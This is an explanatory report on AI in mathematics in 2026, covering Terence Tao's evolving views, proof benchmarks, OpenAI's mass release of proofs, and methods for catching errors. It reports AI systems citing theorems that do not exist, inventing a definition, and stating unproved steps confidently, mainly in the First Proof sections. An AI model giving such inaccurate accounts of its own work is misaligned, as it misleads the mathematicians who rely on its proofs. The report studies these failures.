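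By early 2026 Tao was using AI regularly. In the abstract for his 10 February talk, *Machine assistance and the future of research mathematics* (Tao, 2026), he wrote that machine-assisted methods had "matured rapidly". At a conference at his university in March, he called current models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics because they now saved more time than they wasted.

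In OpenAI's *Terence Tao and Mark Chen on AI and Mathematical Discovery* (2026), the transcript of a conversation on 4 March, Tao said he asks an AI to try to prove inequalities he thinks are true, as well as lemmas he thinks he could prove but doesn't want to work through on paper. He had not yet found the models useful at the deepest level of a problem, where he still worked with pen and paper or with a colleague.

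He told Patel that a paper of the kind he now writes would take about five times as long without AI. But without AI he would write a different paper, with fewer plots, less code and a shallower literature search, so his productivity has not risen fivefold. If he rewrote one of his 2020 papers without these extras, AI would not save him much time. He said the tools had made his papers "richer and broader, but not necessarily deeper".

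Models were least helpful when all the standard methods failed. They could suggest other approaches, but Tao often found that following these up wasted more time than it saved. His favourable verdict that month was therefore about their overall usefulness across many tasks, most of them secondary.

He was speaking at events that AI companies helped to run or publicize. The conversation with Chen was the third of its kind with OpenAI, which then used his "primetime" remark in a headline on its site. He has also worked with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a program scores the model's answers. These ties may have made him more favourable, but in the same month he told Patel that companies publish their successes and not their failures, and asked for standard sets of problems that would show both. Tao (2025) had already stressed on social media that companies' self-reported results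 in mathematics competitions depend heavily on how they ran the test.

Tao's main claim in the Patel interview was that AI had made generating ideas almost effortless, and that checking them was now the bottleneck. People can produce thousands of possible explanations for one scientific problem. Scientists can usually agree on a single paper within a few years, but they cannot do this for a thousand new papers a day. In the conversation with Chen, he gave a rule of thumb that the amount of automation people can use productively is roughly proportional to how strict the checking is.

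The events of the autumn supported this for informal proofs, such as those in the many unverified papers in OpenAI's October release, but not for formal ones. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof the day after its release, despite its length. Strict checking was fast because a computer could do it, but understanding the proof will be slow.

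### The Erdős problems

Tao's evidence in March came largely from the more than a thousand problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. He had been tracking progress on them closely. AI had helped solve about 50, perhaps 20 or 30 of them with little human supervision, and about 600 were still open. Nearly all of the 50 were problems that other mathematicians had hardly written about. A typical solution combined an obscure technique with a result from elsewhere in the literature.

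Tao said that in systematic studies, an AI tool solved any given problem only 1% or 2% of the time. A tool that solves 2% of 1,000 problems still produces 20 solutions, and anyone who reads only about those 20 will think the tool is much better than it is.

The figure does not mean that every problem has a 2% chance of being solved at each attempt. After one very productive month, people ran leading models on all the problems at once, three separate times. The models made minor observations and found existing solutions to some problems in the literature, but they solved no more problems on their own, because the ones they could solve had already been solved.

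Tao compared the models to machines that can jump two metres in a dark landscape of cliffs. They can reach the top of a low wall that nobody has climbed before, but they cannot jump halfway up a high one, find a handhold and continue from there. In his experience, they either solved a problem or failed, leaving little partial progress for others to build on.

This fits the unsupervised attempts on the Erdős problems better than guided work. Ryu's proof had already shown that failed attempts could contain useful ideas if an expert was there to recognize them.

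Patel drew a more optimistic conclusion from the comparison. Once a model can solve problems of a certain difficulty, people can run copies of it on every problem of that difficulty, which they can't do with a human expert. Tao agreed. He thought that models excel at breadth and human experts at depth, so mathematicians should draw up much larger collections of problems. He also expected the next big advance in the models to let them solve a few more of the problems that are now too hard for them.

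### What the autumn overtook

In March Klowden and Tao had written that resolving deep conjectures was "currently out of reach of a completely autonomous AI", though they thought it very plausible that AI would soon greatly assist people in doing so. They added that new technology might overtake anything they said, and it soon did. On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to *After Math*, a guest post on Tao's blog (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026). The problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, is to determine whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The announcement started a debate about how to divide the credit between people and the machine.

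Three days later Tao joined 24 other Fields medallists in a declaration. They said that the models had improved so much in a few months that they could solve major open problems in many fields, and that the companies' goals were "severely misaligned" with those of mathematicians (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*).

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, is a more direct test of what Tao had told Patel. He had expected a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. He did not think a fully autonomous attempt was the right approach, but he could imagine smart people solving such a problem with extremely powerful tools. When Patel asked when AI would make almost all mathematical progress, Tao replied that combinations of people and AI would dominate "for a lot longer".

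The proof of November 2026 is consistent with part of this, since Levent Alpöge, an expert, guided Claude over months of repeated work. But *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so the collaboration was not equal throughout. Most of the results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, which is much closer to the one-shot approach that Tao doubted. It is not yet clear whether the Riemann proof contains the new mathematics Tao expected. According to Torres, one number theorist observed that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and nobody has yet read all of it.

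*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's. Buckmaster was one of the four researchers whose neural network Tao had cited in his 2025 article.

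### *Math 2.0*

Between the two results, on 9 October, Tao gave a public lecture at the California Institute of Technology. He had planned it more than a year earlier under the title "Machine Assisted Proof". The original abstract, still on the page for Caltech's *AIM Public Lecture Series* (2026), describes a survey of how computers have helped mathematicians, with some speculation about the future. In the blog post *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), he explains that recent events had changed the talk significantly. He also added the talk's content to a "living summary" of his views on AI, which an AI maintains for him.

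Tao's slides, *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), go well beyond what he said in March. He writes that people with enough computing power and a leading model can now solve, fairly quickly, many open problems that mathematicians used to think difficult. Increasingly often, he adds, the person writing the prompt needs no special expertise.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) made the same observation four days earlier in *Mathematics of the Future*. They write that a model can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no help from a mathematician. Their point is about obtaining a solution, not checking it. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, another guest post on Tao's blog, calls the October papers a watershed but notes that some are wrong. Expertise also still mattered for the hardest result of the year, for which Alpöge spent months guiding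 the model.

Tao also warned in the lecture against taking the successes as typical. He said that most problems at the current frontier remain unsolved even after massive amounts of computation, despite the impression that press releases and social media give. Calegari's assessment of the Langlands program, a network of conjectures that connects number theory with other parts of mathematics, supports this. Calegari writes that OpenAI's release made "barely a dent" in the program's general problems.

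The Riemann proof, six weeks later, does not refute Tao's statement, because one problem, however famous, is weak evidence about most problems. But it is hard to see what would refute it, because a problem leaves the frontier when someone solves it and mathematicians then pose new ones, so the problems at the frontier are always mostly unsolved. A fixed list such as the Erdős problems avoids this difficulty, because one can count how many were open on a given date and how many a new model has solved since.

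Tao also argues that the frontier will always expand, because there are infinitely many mathematical problems and no limit to how difficult they can be. This is true, so AI cannot finish mathematics, but it does not follow that people will help solve the problems that remain.

### Why ability is so uneven

Tao has long resisted describing AI as simply good or bad at mathematics. In July 2025 he warned against treating its capability as a single quantity, as if AI either could or could not do a given task. Klowden and Tao found it superhuman at some tasks and very bad at others. In *Math 2.0* he calls its performance "extremely jagged".

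Proofs have three features that suit machine learning. Mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof, and a computer can check one in Lean. A proof is purely digital, so nobody has to run an experiment or build anything to test it. And most of the literature a model might need is available digitally. AI companies therefore concentrated on mathematics ahead of fields that lack one or more of these features. Tao says AI does much worse on tasks that are subjective, depend on the physical world or have little data behind them.

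In the conversation with Chen, Tao divided a mathematical project into posing a problem, proposing strategies, choosing among them, carrying one out, checking it and explaining the result. Automating one of these tasks can make another harder. If a model proposes hundreds of strategies and they can't be tested automatically, somebody has to sort through them all.

One of Tao's examples in the Patel interview is Carl Friedrich Gauss, who made a table of primes and noticed that the number of primes up to X is roughly X divided by the natural logarithm of X. For X = 1,000 the formula gives about 145, and the true number is 168. For X = 1,000,000 it gives about 72,400, and the true number is 78,498. The error falls from about 14% to about 8%, which suggests that the guess is right but does not prove it. Later mathematicians proved it. A program can check such a proof, but there is no agreed way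 for a program to calculate how strongly the table supported the guess. Tao would like a semi-formal language for arguments of this kind, but calls it "more of a wish than a plan".

It can take even longer to judge a scientific theory. Copernicus placed the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits, but his predictions were less accurate than those of the older theory, which astronomers had been adjusting for more than a thousand years. A program that scored theories by the accuracy of their predictions would have rejected his. The new theory became the more accurate one only when Kepler replaced its circular orbits with ellipses.

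A pattern can fit the data by accident. Johann Bode fitted a rule to the distances of the known planets from the Sun, and Uranus and Ceres, discovered later, agreed with it. Then astronomers found Neptune, whose distance was far from what the rule predicted. In Tao's view, this is why Kepler needed Tycho Brahe's precise observations as much as he needed ideas.

Companies invested most in the areas where answers are easy to check, so the models' weakness elsewhere may be due partly to less effort and partly to the nature of the tasks. *Math 2.0* includes no measurements that would separate the two causes.

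### What changed and what stayed

Tao's view changed most clearly on data. In 2024 he thought that a lack of data was holding AI back in mathematics, because papers leave out failed attempts. By October 2026 he listed large, high-quality datasets among the reasons for AI's success. A likely explanation is that training on checkable answers gave the models failed attempts of their own to learn from, even though the published literature still left them out.

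He also changed his mind about who can get results. In 2024 he expected mathematicians to direct the AIs, and in March 2026 he still thought the best work would come from experts and models together. In October he said the user often needs no expertise.

In 2014 Tao wanted computers to check papers because referees and co-authors can check only so much. He still wanted this in 2026, by then because models write far more proofs than people can read. He also still believes that mathematicians will find new work when machines take over their old work. He told Patel that mathematicians once spent much of their time solving differential equations for physicists, and moved on when software could do it. Sequencing the genome of one organism used to take a whole doctorate and now costs about $1,000, yet genetics is still thriving.

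These examples may be a poor guide to what happens next. Klowden and Tao themselves write that earlier technologies mostly affected secondary parts of scholarly work, such as communicating results, while modern AI can automate large parts of the creative process. When software became able to solve differential equations, mathematicians moved on to problems it could not solve. They can do the same now only if models still do some important work badly. Tao's account of models' uneven ability suggests that this work may include choosing problems, judging conjectures and explaining results, but he has not claimed that models will stay weak there.

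## How often are the models' proofs correct?

The rate depends on the problems, the system and how much error the graders allow. In one test from autumn 2026, the best system solved nine of ten problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not published. In another test that autumn, the best system solved two of 68 open problems. The most useful evidence comes from tests like these, in which people fix a list of problems in advance and report every result.

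### First Proof

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). Each had a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk. The group kept the proofs secret because models search the literature so well that a correct answer to a published problem may only show that the model found it there. The group did not treat this first batch as a benchmark, since it had no grading scheme and anyone could enter with any amount of human help.

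The organizers ran the second batch themselves, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. They chose ten new problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages, gave each system 24 hours and allowed no human help during the run. Thirty specialists then refereed the solutions, which carried animal names to hide which system had written each one.

Each solution had at least two referees and received one of four verdicts. "Essentially flawless" and "minor revisions" counted as passes. A proof with a real mathematical error could still pass with minor revisions, but only if the error was so clearly fixable by an expert that nobody would need to check the repair. "Major revisions" meant the strategy might work after significant further effort, and "reject" meant it was not clearly salvageable.

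One of the four systems was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, working from a single prompt. The other three were harnesses from academic teams. ProofCouncil (Zurich and Aarhus) and the UCLA harness relied mainly on the same ChatGPT model. Princeton's Momus used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tao is one of the UCLA team's principal investigators.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Passed | Cost |
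|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one of the four systems, but no single system passed more than six. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed (44%) and five were essentially flawless (13%). ProofCouncil has one fewer solution than the others because errors on OpenAI's servers stopped it from answering the sixth problem. The organizers thought it plausible that it would have solved that problem too, and Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best score as "six or seven". Timeouts also corrupted at least four of Momus's calls to the model.

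Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate. If a system had a 50% chance of solving each problem independently, it would solve from two to eight of them about 98% of the time. The difference between five passes and six is therefore very weak evidence that one system is better.

The choice of problems also affects the rate. Before the test, the contributors tried their problems on several models with a 30-minute limit, and those models solved none of the ten that the organizers kept. This made the set harder for AI than a random sample of research lemmas. However, each contributor knew that their problem had a short proof, which nobody can know about an open problem.

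The time people spent on a problem was a poor predictor of whether the systems could solve it. The sixth problem, about lattices built from trees, took its two contributors four to five months of serious work, and two systems gave essentially flawless proofs. The fourth, about maps between four-dimensional boxes, took Larry Guth of MIT about two weeks at a third of his working time, but no system made substantial progress on it. Existing literature helped the systems a good deal. Three of them solved the second problem by adapting Richard Schwartz's published proof of a closely related theorem, though none properly credited him. But ProofCouncil's solution to the fifth problem, on random heat equations, was new and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human solution had.

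The rejected solutions often covered routine steps in great detail but skipped the hardest one. On Guth's problem, ChatGPT cited one of his earlier papers for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. In another solution, it cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, an error that a non-specialist could easily miss. Several other rejected solutions included an admission that they were incomplete, which makes them much less likely to mislead a reader.

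### The third batch

First Proof (2026) published the results of a third batch on 14 October. The ten problems had proofs of up to 12 pages, and five systems each had 24 hours. This time, systems could lose points for wrong answers. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, an unanswered problem scored zero, and a solution needed an average of at least 0.5 to count as correct.

ProofCouncil, a harness now built mainly on OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36, so the harness solved two more problems at about 52 times the cost. A harness does not always help. MerLean, which First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) also lists as using GPT-6 Astra, solved only four.

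Anthropic's entry, Siege, solved three problems and declined to answer five of the others, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). It therefore solved 30% of the problems, but 60% of the proofs it submitted were correct. A mathematician with little time to check proofs may prefer such a system to one that solves four problems and submits six wrong proofs. The fifth entry, Humanize, ran on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. All its submissions contained major errors, and the run cost about $2,000.

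OpenAI's model had five passes in the second batch and seven in the third, which First Proof presents as progress. Jiang and colleagues warn against combining the batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. Those changes are also a reason for caution in comparing the batches. Still, every problem in the third batch was solved by at least one system, including problems in several kinds of geometry and topology, whereas three problems in the second batch were solved by none of the four systems.

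A correct proof could still be poorly cited or poorly explained. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition.

### The Erdős problems

Jiang and colleagues summarize a study in which Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia tried 700 of Paul Erdős's problems that an online database listed as open. Liu explains that Aletheia writes a proof in ordinary language, checks it and revises it. The study produced answers to 13 of them, or about 2%. Eight of these answers were already in the literature. The other five seemed to be new, although Liu counts only four as solved autonomously. New solutions therefore made up less than 1% of the problems tried, a little below the 1% or 2% that Tao quoted in March.

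An answer can be logically correct and still fail to solve the intended problem. Erdős posed his questions over several decades in scattered papers and talks, and a short version may leave out a condition that he took for granted. Suppose that a list asks for infinitely many whole-number solutions of

x³ + y³ = z³ + w³

and forgets to exclude the trivial ones. A model can set x = z and y = w, which gives infinitely many solutions and tells nobody anything new. A program that checked the equation would accept every one of them. Someone who knows why the question is interesting has to decide whether the answer addresses it.

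The label "open" can also mislead, because a listed problem may already have been solved. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester maintains the database, which on 31 October 2025 listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. That autumn, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reported published solutions to ten problems that the database had not marked as solved. Finding them was useful, since mathematicians had wasted time on problems that others had already settled. But Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, had posted that GPT-5 had itself solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because the model had found papers he didn't know about. Weil deleted the post. Liu gives another example from January 2026, when people credited GPT-5.2 Pro with solving problem 397, which turned out to be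 a question from a 2012 selection test for China's school olympiad team.

### Why FrontierMath gives two very different rates

Epoch AI, which measures progress in AI, runs a benchmark called FrontierMath. Mathematicians wrote research-level questions for Tier 4, its hardest standard level. Each answer is a single exact number, usually with at least 20 digits, so a program can mark it. Yang-Hui He, who contributed to Tier 4, reports that models scored close to zero in April 2025 and about 10% that October. By summer 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable had reached about 90%, and OpenAI's latest models have since scored slightly higher.

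FrontierMath also has a set of open problems, which nobody had solved when mathematicians submitted them. By autumn 2026 AI had helped to solve ten of the 49. The proposers and referees had graded the problems by importance in advance:

| Importance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 22 | 6 |
| Solid result | 18 | 2 |
| Major advance | 6 | 1 |
| Breakthrough | 3 | 1 |

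The main reason for the gap is that somebody had already solved every Tier 4 problem with existing methods. An open problem may need a method that nobody has invented, and earlier mathematicians have usually solved the easy problems on any list.

A Tier 4 problem also requires less than an open problem does. A model cannot guess a 20-digit number, but it can calculate one by relying on an unproved conjecture or a pattern it noticed in small cases. To solve an open problem, it usually has to give a complete proof or construct an object with the required properties. One of the ten solutions was a polynomial whose symmetries form a finite group called M₂₃. Mathematicians had looked for such a polynomial for many years.

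Training on other questions with numerical answers may also have helped the models on Tier 4. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems and solutions. This might raise OpenAI's scores, but it doesn't explain why scores are high overall, since Anthropic's model also reached 90%.

The Tier 4 score also comes from one model working alone on every question, while the ten solved problems are the combined result of everyone who tried. People worked with the AI on five of those ten, and AI alone solved the other five, or about 10% of the 49. Yang-Hui He concludes from Tier 4 that AI can solve a generic, well-defined research problem 90% of the time. The results on the open problems suggest that this is far too optimistic for questions whose answers nobody knows.

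*FrontierMath Erdős* reports a still lower figure from a stricter test. From the 652 Erdős problems open in August 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 that they considered interesting and difficult. Five AI systems worked on all 68 without human help, with a budget of $300 per problem. To succeed, a system had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

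The requirement to use Lean rules out wrong proofs but also some correct ones. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes an 18-page paper that could cite a deep theorem. Because Lean's library did not contain that theorem, the formal version had to prove it from first principles. Models may therefore have failed some problems in the test because they could not formalize an argument within the budget.

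### OpenAI's release of 6 October

The largest collection of AI proofs came from an unreleased OpenAI model. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly 9% of them. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. By that count, it fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given.

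That is a higher rate than in *FrontierMath Erdős*, but the problem sets, budgets and standards of proof differed. OpenAI said that a typical result used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate would cost between $100 and $1,000.

About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. For these, someone still had to check that each formal statement matched the original problem, and four days after the release nobody had done this for the whole collection. For the rest, readers had to rely on proofs written in prose. Fortnow (2026), who lists the computer science results in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

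OpenAI withdrew three papers less than 24 hours after posting them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October it had also repaired 14 others. Together these make up 2.4% of the 722 papers, but this is not an estimate of the error rate. Specialists could not have read everything in four days, so more errors may remain in the papers without Lean proofs. Repairs are also normal for new research, as Leech and colleagues point out, and a repaired proof may be sound.

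Outsiders have confirmed individual results, but there is no reliable total for the whole release. In one of the most important results, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control how evenly the primes are spread, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. An outsider replicated the accompanying Lean proof. Another result was a method for multiplying two large n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4*, Maier (November 2026) reports that outside researchers have since proved this for themselves.

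*What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined 38 groups of results from the release and found that 19 were labeled as having a formalized main result. In many cases the label meant only that Lean files were present. The audit did not compile every file or trace all the proofs' dependencies, so it could not confirm all 19.

Tracing those dependencies matters because some of the papers rely on one another. One paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. At release, its 62-page proof depended on two new, unconfirmed results from the same collection. If each of the three papers had a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that the whole argument held would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

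Experts disagreed about what further checking would find. Goldberg (2026), a computer scientist at Oxford, predicted in *Mathematics and AI* that the results would turn out to be true. Yang-Hui He later wrote that mathematicians generally agreed the collection ranged from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that were wrong.

### The main results of 2026

The release was part of a remarkable year, in which AI settled problems that had been open for decades. People checked the main results in different ways:

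| Month | Result | AI system | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Counterexample to the unit distance conjecture | Unreleased OpenAI model | Mathematicians verified a shorter version of the proof |
| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions | Claude Fable 5 | Direct calculation |
| August | A group that is not sofic, and nine other results | OpenAI's Astra, before release | Lean |
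| August | A complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere | Unreleased Claude model | Lean |
| September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI's Astra and an unreleased Claude model | Lean |
| October | No zeros of the zeta function with real part above 7/8 | Unreleased OpenAI model | Lean, replicated by an outsider |
| October | Multiplication of n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps | Unreleased OpenAI model | Outside researchers proved it again |
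| October | Local smoothing conjecture | OpenAI's models | Lean |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | Claude, guided by Levent Alpöge | Lean |

In his 1946 unit distance conjecture, Erdős proposed that, among n points in a plane, the number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI's model disproved this with methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in the problem had not been using. *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026) points to a shorter version of the disproof that people have verified.

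The Jacobian counterexample was far easier to check. The conjecture is about maps given by polynomials, such as one that turns three numbers into three others. The Jacobian determinant measures how a map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first. A map refutes this if its determinant meets that condition but it sends two different points to the same place, since no map can undo that. Goldberg writes that the counterexample takes a few lines and that anyone can check it. The two-dimensional case, which interests specialists most, is still open.

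The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, is about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI (October 2026) published the proof and its Lean version in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

### What is lost when failures go unreported

A table of successes cannot show how often a model succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator". In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) repeats his March complaint that failures go unreported, which he calls reporting bias. He adds that people often leave out how many attempts they made, how much human help the model had, what the computing cost and how close the solution was to existing work.

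OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* called the ten August results "a selection" and put the cost of each at less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent similar sums on without solving them. If it tried 20 problems in total at $2,000 each, the ten successes cost $4,000 each. If it tried 1,000, they cost $200,000 each. The theorems are proved in either case, because Lean accepted them, but a university deciding whether to pay for such research would want to know which figure is closer.

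Selection among attempts at the same problem has a similar effect. For the first batch of First Proof, OpenAI sometimes submitted the best of a few attempts, which people had picked out, as it explains in *First Proof submissions*. Suppose that a model solves a certain kind of problem in 20% of independent attempts. The chance of at least one correct proof in five attempts is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

If a model has a 20% chance of proving each problem correctly and makes five independent attempts, an expert who can recognize a correct proof will report success on about 67% of problems. A user who runs the model once, or who cannot tell which of the five proofs are correct, will get a correct proof only 20% of the time.

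A mathematician who receives a complete-looking proof from a model needs to know how often such proofs from that model are correct. OpenAI's figure of 372 out of about 4,000 does not give this rate, even though it includes the number of attempts, because it does not show what happened on the other 3,600 or so problems. A new proof from the model would deserve some trust if the model admitted defeat on those problems, but very little if it wrote thousands of convincing but wrong proofs that OpenAI discarded.

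First Proof avoids much of this problem by publishing the rejected solutions along with the referees' reports, costs and logs. Other researchers can then see which problems a system failed on and whether it reported the failure. For its next batch, in January 2027, First Proof plans to test freely downloadable models separately to find out how they fail.

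## How are errors found, and when is checking worth the time?

Many of the wrong solutions in First Proof's second batch contained pages of correct mathematics, and the referees had to find the few lines where the argument failed. Their reports, which Abouzaid and colleagues summarize solution by solution, show what models tend to get wrong and how experts notice the errors.

### What the errors look like

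A common fault is to state a step confidently without proving it. The eighth problem concerned matroids, which generalize the idea of independence in linear algebra. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro worked through the easy material at length but gave only one vague paragraph to the most important step, which it claimed followed by standard arguments. The referees found that those arguments were not enough and that the works ChatGPT cited had nothing to do with the claim.

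Citations can mislead even when the source exists. On the same problem, ProofCouncil relied on a supposedly known fact and cited two sources for it, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees concluded that the general statement was not in the literature. They thought it was probably true and spent a long time working out how someone might prove it.

A model can also change a definition. The tenth problem asked about proper proximality, a property of certain algebras of operators. Momus made up a definition and cited a paper that predates the general form of the concept, so the rest of its solution was about a different property.

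Other errors come from using an earlier step as if it had proved more than it did. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. The solution first showed that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later lemma treated this as proof that all the non-zero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second.

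A model's prose gives readers little help in finding such errors. Tao points out that a human author usually leaves signs of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. In its polished text, the hard steps can look as easy as the routine ones.

### Where to look first

A reader can save time by starting with quick tests that might settle the matter, first comparing the statement in the proof with the original problem. On Larry Guth's problem about four-dimensional boxes, the UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts, so the referees could reject it whether or not the details were right.

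Next, the reader looks for the key lemma, where the main difficulty lies. One warning sign is a lemma that seems too strong. In the third problem, on probability, ChatGPT's argument depended on a lemma that would imply a form of an open conjecture. Such a lemma was very unlikely to follow easily from existing papers, and the papers ChatGPT cited did not contain it.

The reader then tries small cases and other simple tests that a true statement must pass. Momus's solution to Guth's problem failed a scaling test on its first page, where it stated two inequalities about boxes R and S. A referee noted that scaling both boxes by a factor of c multiplies the left sides by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵.

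To see why this is fatal, suppose that for one pair of boxes the left side is 10 and the right side is 20, as the inequality allows. If the boxes shrink to a tenth of their size, the left side becomes 10 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.001 and the right side becomes 20 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.0002, so the left is now larger and the inequality fails. If the inequality pointed the other way, enlarging the boxes would break it. The numbers are only illustrative, but the argument works for any pair of boxes, and a reader can use it without reading the rest of the solution.

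The next step is to check the citations, starting with those the key lemma depends on. The harnesses in First Proof tried to check their own citations and still got many wrong.

Reading line by line comes last because it takes longest. A proof that passes the quick tests still needs it, because those tests can only show that a proof is wrong. One referee thought ProofCouncil's approach to the tenth problem was correct, but estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to fix the write-up.

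Barkallah and colleagues similarly told the models they used as checkers to confirm that the proof addressed the assigned problem, look up definitions, check how the proof used each cited result, and search for counterexamples.

### How well people spot errors

Experts often disagree about how serious an error is. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts independently graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. These figures measure agreement on grades, not how often an expert misses an error altogether. Olympiad graders also have a marking scheme, which the referee of a new theorem does not.

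Some errors in research survive for years. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, recalls that Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, found a false key lemma in one of his own important papers long after publication. Readers had trusted him and had not checked the hard technical arguments in detail. When a language model writes the proof, readers may be unable to check it even if they try. The First Proof organizers found some solutions from the first batch of problems nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*.

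### How well models spot errors

Researchers test models as graders by giving them proofs in which people have already found the errors. Barkallah and colleagues used three collections of increasing difficulty:

| Material | Model and method | Known errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 200 model-written solutions to competition problems | GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs | About 90% of wrong steps |
| 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected | GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs | About 60% |
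| 16 First Proof solutions with 24 errors | GPT-5.5, one run | 54% |
| The same 16 solutions, split into blocks | GPT-5.5, one run | 66% |

In the last row, a model rewrote each proof as a series of blocks, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument, and then checked the blocks separately. This makes it easier to notice a jump like the one from "not both d and −d" to "all the same sign". Repeating the check on the First Proof solutions found almost nothing new without the blocks, and raised the share of errors found only to 71% with them. Under both methods, roughly a quarter of the model's objections matched nothing that the referees had reported. With only 24 errors, these percentages are rough.

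In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), Nie, Ye and colleagues asked how many wrong proofs a model could reject while rejecting no more than 5% of the correct ones. They chose fairly weak models to simulate problems that are too hard for the grader. When one of these models voted 16 times on each First Proof solution, it rejected only 36% of the wrong ones. Adding more votes eventually stopped helping.

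They then split the job into two stages. The model first searched the whole proof and smaller parts of it for possible errors, then judged whether each one was real and serious. This raised the rejection rate to 58%, and extra training for the second stage raised it to 62%. On problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, the same changes raised the rate from 38% to 70% and then to 90%. Models seem to be better at judging a specific objection than a whole proof. Users can therefore ask for the exact line that fails and the reason, then check that objection themselves.

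Other tests also found that models grade proofs imperfectly. None of the 20 models that Ospanov and colleagues tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. In *SnapJudge* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored proofs from withdrawn conference submissions and gave a flawed proof a worse score than a sound one 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *QEDBench* (2026) reports that several models gave average scores 0.18 to 0.36 higher than human graders did. On that scale, people gave the best model's proofs an average of 0.91.

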